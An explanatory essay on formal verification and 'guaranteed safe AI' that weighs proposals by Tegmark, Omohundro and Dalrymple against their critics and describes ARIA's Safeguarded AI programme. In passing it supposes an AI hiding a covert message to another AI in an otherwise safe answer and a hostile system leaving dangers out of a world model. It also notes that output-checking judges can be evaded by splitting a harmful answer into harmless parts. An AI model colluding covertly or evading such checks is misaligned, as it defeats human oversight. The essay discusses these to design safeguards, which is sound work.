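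Most programs in this world would not be neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots. A neural network's behaviour depends on as many as billions of numbers, called parameters, which training sets automatically. Tegmark and Omohundro think the insides of these networks are too messy for proofs. They want AI to work out how to do a task, then write what it has learned as ordinary code. That involves four jobs:

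1. Find a method.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code to meet it.
4. Prove that the code does meet it.

In 2023 they thought jobs 3 and 4 were the really hard ones. They wanted people to keep job 2, with help from AI. Job 2 is sometimes easy, as with the rule that nobody may get into a computer without valid credentials. They left the rule "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

### A guarantee that need not be zero

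Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set a more flexible standard. (Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 researchers who wrote it.) They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings and how uncertain those effects are;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
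- a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model, in a form that other people can check.

For a program that controls an electricity grid, the world model might cover the power stations, electricity demand and cable temperatures. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in 1,000 a year. The verifier would have to show that the program keeps the risk within that limit.

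One in 1,000 is not zero, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not require zero. They accept a proof that the system never breaks its specification, but they also accept a proven upper limit on the probability that it will. Failing that, they accept an estimate of the limit that becomes more reliable the longer a computer works on it. They grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide. These are some of the levels:

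| | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0: none | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Low | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: ordinary language, which an AI system interprets | 2: a standard set of tests |
| High | 3: experts have audited all of it | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |
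| Highest | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues assign level 9 to a proof that the probability of failure is zero "relative to the world model". Combined with the top levels of the other two scales, such a proof would cover everything people care about in every possible world. That would come close to zero risk from every hazard, but Dalrymple and colleagues do not ask for that combination.

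They also show how doubt about the world model weakens a proof. Suppose the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, and engineers prove that a system meets its specification for *n* steps. The probability that it does so in the real world is then at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

If *ε* is 1 in 100,000 and the system takes one step a second, this comes to 96.5% after an hour but only 42% after a day. The real figure may be much higher, because a wrong model often does no harm, but the proof cannot establish that.

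### A model that errs on the side of caution

Critics object that a proof covers only a model of the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson expects proofs to cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, had a guarantee that its software was free of internal faults, but no proof that the lander would land safely or that the software would survive a short circuit. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 researchers, quotes and answers Dickson's essay in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

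Ammann agrees that every model is imperfect, but replies that an imperfect model can still support a guarantee if it includes everything that can happen, even if it also includes some things that can't. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

Suppose a drone must never drift over a school, but the wind can carry it for three seconds before it corrects its course. Engineers can use a model in which the wind may blow from any direction, at any speed up to 60 km/h, and change at any moment. In that model, the drone drifts at most 50 metres before it corrects its course, so it will never drift over the school if it aims to stay more than 50 metres away. The proof needs no weather forecast, so it also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would require complete data about starting conditions.

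Caution makes the drone less useful, because a gap of 17 metres would be enough in an ordinary wind of 20 km/h. The model is also sound only if the wind never exceeds 60 km/h, since at 80 km/h the drone drifts 67 metres. Mobileye's engineers had the same problem when modelling how hard the car ahead might brake. Overapproximation can therefore allow for imprecision in a model, but not for a false assumption, such as a wind limit that is too low.

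Ammann suggests guarding against a wrong model by adding a monitor that compares the model with the world and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. The main system then only has to stay in situations where the backup could still take over, and engineers need to verify this just a step or two ahead. That makes short guarantees more useful than Dickson thinks. For example, a drone with a wind gauge could land when the wind reaches 50 km/h, although a sudden gust might still hit it on the way down.

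Dickson also objects that advocates of these methods promise failure rates of 0%. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, because engineers can also prove, for example, that a part has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. Dickson's description fits Dalrymple and colleagues much less well than it fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of systems that provably cannot do harm.

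Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that engineers who prove a system safe in a world model have "just moved" the problem, because they still have to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they asked directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

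Moving a problem is worthwhile if that makes it easier to solve. The problem gets easier for a power grid because physicists know how much a current heats a cable. Nobody has a comparable model of how a conversation will affect a lonely teenager. Ammann accepts this limit and considers the approach promising for grids and supply chains but not for chatbots.

An AI system could also do harm in ways that its specification doesn't mention. Suppose it chooses the order in which ten trains leave a depot, and any order is safe. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, so its choice could carry a hidden message of almost 22 bits to another AI system. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. For example, the specification could require alphabetical order, so that the system can only give that answer or decline to answer.

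### Three promises about a DNA machine

Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA machines to work only with a proof of safety. Dickson doubts that anyone will build such a machine, and Hatfield-Dodds says building one would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not even know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Ammann replies with another cautious model. A virus has to enter human cells to infect them, so a computer could check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the DNA if any pair might let the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a narrower promise, that the machine cannot make certain pathogens.

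These proposals differ in what the machine must never make:

| The machine never makes | What the proof has to model | What could still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| a sequence on a stated list | the machine | a pathogen that isn't on the list, or halves of one from two machines |
| anything that lets a virus into human cells | the machine, and how proteins bind | a gene for a poison, or a virus that kills crops |
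| anything that could harm people | the machine, human biology and everything people might do with the DNA | nothing, if anyone could write the specification |

The critics are right about the bottom row, but their objection hardly applies to the top row, which requires only comparing sequences. The middle row requires predicting how proteins bind without missing any dangerous pair, and Ammann admits that the full plan is too hard for now.

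Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann would use cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular machine. That seems feasible, but the hardware is then another thing that could fail.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can ever write a complete specification of harm. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let *O* be the true division of situations into harmful and harmless, and *S* the specification. The entropy H(*O*) measures how uncertain someone is about whether a situation is harmful before consulting the specification. The mutual information I(*O*; *S*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that some always remains:

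I(*O*; *S*) < H(*O*).

Young only sketches a proof, arguing that harm lies outside the specification and so must contain information the specification lacks. That conclusion does not follow. If someone tosses a coin and writes down the result, the coin is outside the note, but the note still removes all uncertainty about how the coin landed.

Young's argument from disagreement is better. A hospital may have to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Doctors who agree on every medical fact could still disagree about which choice does less harm, so no specification of "harm" will satisfy all of them. This is a serious problem for a promise of no harm of any kind, but not for a promise that a pump will never give a patient more than 10 mg.

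An incomplete specification can also be enough for safety. Suppose 10 of the 100 kinds of mushroom in a forest are poisonous, and all 10 are among the 30 red kinds. A rule against eating red mushrooms does not identify the poisonous ones, but nobody who follows it will eat one. The rule removes only 41% of the uncertainty about which mushrooms are poisonous. This percentage can't be a correct measure of how safe a system is, although Young proposes it as one. A rule that banned the 90 harmless kinds and allowed the 10 poisonous ones would score 100%, because reversing it would show exactly which kinds are poisonous.

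### Impossibility claims from computability

Other impossibility claims start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can determine the safety of every other program. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this to harm. Its proof follows the same steps as the one about opening a valve, but replaces opening the valve with an instruction that harms people.

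They add two assumptions to get from there to the claim in their title. The first is that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and the second is that its language includes an instruction that harms people. They dismiss restricted programs as useless for solving problems such as epidemics and poverty, arguing that a machine needs powerful sensors and must take in the state of the world to do so.

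*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, answers that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

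The reply could go further, because even a machine that does run arbitrary programs can have provable limits. Suppose its only output is a green lamp. Nobody can say for every program whether the lamp will ever light, but anyone who trusts the wiring can prove that the machine will never open a valve to which it has no connection. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any AI powerful enough for AGI will behave unpredictably. The same answer applies, since a machine can be unpredictable in one respect and provably limited in another. (A useful machine does need more outputs than a lamp, and each one makes the proof harder.)

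Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such questions are with about 40 tiny programs that nobody had managed to prove would run forever. That example now counts against their argument, because in 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled every case with a machine-checked proof.

So Rice's theorem rules out a checker that could correctly certify or reject every program. It does not rule out zero risk from named causes for one suitably designed system. It also doesn't show that zero risk from every hazard is impossible. The obstacle to that is that nobody can write the specification or the world model.

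In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and conclude that engineers should build AI from parts with proven properties, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. In a simple design they describe, a second program, the judge, examines each output of an AI model, and a harmless stock reply replaces any output the judge rejects. As long as the model and the judge always finish running, the combined system provably never gives an output that the judge rejects.

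This proof is correct, but it rules out only the kinds of harmful output that the judge recognises. Melo and colleagues agree that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A judge that looks at one answer at a time could also approve ten individually harmless answers that together explain how to make a bomb.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out a related weakness in an earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). If a programmer puts the model in a loop, so that it keeps acting on its own results, the combined system may never finish, and the guarantee for single outputs no longer covers it. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about plans to build only harmless tools, since putting a tool in a loop is enough to make it an agent. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. They acknowledge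 that this does not make a system safe, because a program can launch a missile and then stop.

Tegmark and Omohundro also overstate the case when they say that malicious AI will very likely find a weakness if there is no proof of safety. A program can be safe without a proof. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in the axioms of mathematics and open a valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve stays shut forever and there is no weakness to find. But Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that this program is safe. Such programs are rare in practice, so it is still sensible to insist on a proof for dangerous equipment.

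### What anyone can prove about a neural network

In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved facts about neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For instance, they proved that one network always advises a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Each network had 300 neurons. Later tools can prove simpler facts about networks with millions of parameters, for example that tiny changes to a particular photograph won't change how the network labels it. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle.

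One reason is that each neuron in these networks is either on or off for a given input. With 300 neurons there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Tools can skip most of them, but each additional neuron doubles the maximum number of combinations.

Overapproximation avoids going through the combinations, but it loses precision. Suppose two neurons each output the same number *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The difference is always 0. A tool that tracks only the range of each neuron has two outputs between 0 and 1, so it calculates that the difference lies between −1 and 1. This range includes the true answer but is wider than necessary, and over many layers the ranges can become too wide to prove anything useful.

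Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes another approach, in which an AI system searches for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that shows a network is safe, without following everything the network might do. Similarly, friction means that a ball rolling in a bowl can only lose energy, so if it starts with too little to reach the rim, it can never get out. We can know this without calculating the ball's path. For a network that controls a power grid, the certificate would be a quantity that behaves like the ball's energy. Finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking one takes much less computation.

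Even with a tool that could handle the largest networks, researchers would need an exact specification of what to prove about them. "Turn right if an aircraft approaches from the left" is one, but nobody has an equally exact specification for a harmless conversation.

In April 2025 more than 100 people from universities, AI companies and governments in 11 countries met to discuss research priorities. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports where the participants broadly agreed. It states that formal verification "provides a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

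### ARIA changes course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, through a programme that Dalrymple led at first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes its original goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

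In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put more effort into tools for writing and checking proofs instead. It later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus.

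Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that it moved £18 million into the tools partly because countries have become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. ARIA adds that the programme was designed on the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that events have disproved this. A gatekeeper protects only against the AI systems that operate through it. If a grid company installs one, its own AI may be provably unable to cause a blackout, but a criminal elsewhere can still use a different AI to attack the grid.

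Securing the grid's software against such attacks does not require the criminal's cooperation. Ammann cites an American military project in which verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carries people. The approach worked, but the labour needed for the proofs grew too fast as systems got larger. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that labour.

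### Seventeen million lines

Recent results in mathematics support the bet. When Ammann answered the critics, the evidence of progress was a rise in AI's success rate on one set of formal mathematics problems, from 26% to 63% in a year. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

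*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also in September. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

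A program checks all 17 million lines, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this spares mathematicians from checking and rechecking their work by hand. People still have to read the final statement, the definitions behind it and any assumptions, to make sure the proof is about the right thing. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, and a formal version existed more than a year before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that included it.

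AI has therefore made job 4, proving, far easier than it was in 2023, and it also writes code quickly. But the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians agree on its specification, which takes only a few lines, and it needs no world model because prime numbers don't depend on the physical world. The record so far fits Dickson's view that AI would help with proofs, but that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification.

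AI may make those earlier jobs easier too. Ammann suggests using it to find surprising consequences of a draft specification. For example, it might find that the rule about overdoses allows a broken pump. But Ammann doesn't want AI to write world models without human review, since a mistaken or hostile system could leave out the danger that matters. As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to examine those most carefully.

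Amazon already combines proof and testing for Cedar, its language for rules about who may use which data. According to Lean's website, engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the real software on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs cover every input to the model, but engineers need testing to check whether the real software matches it.
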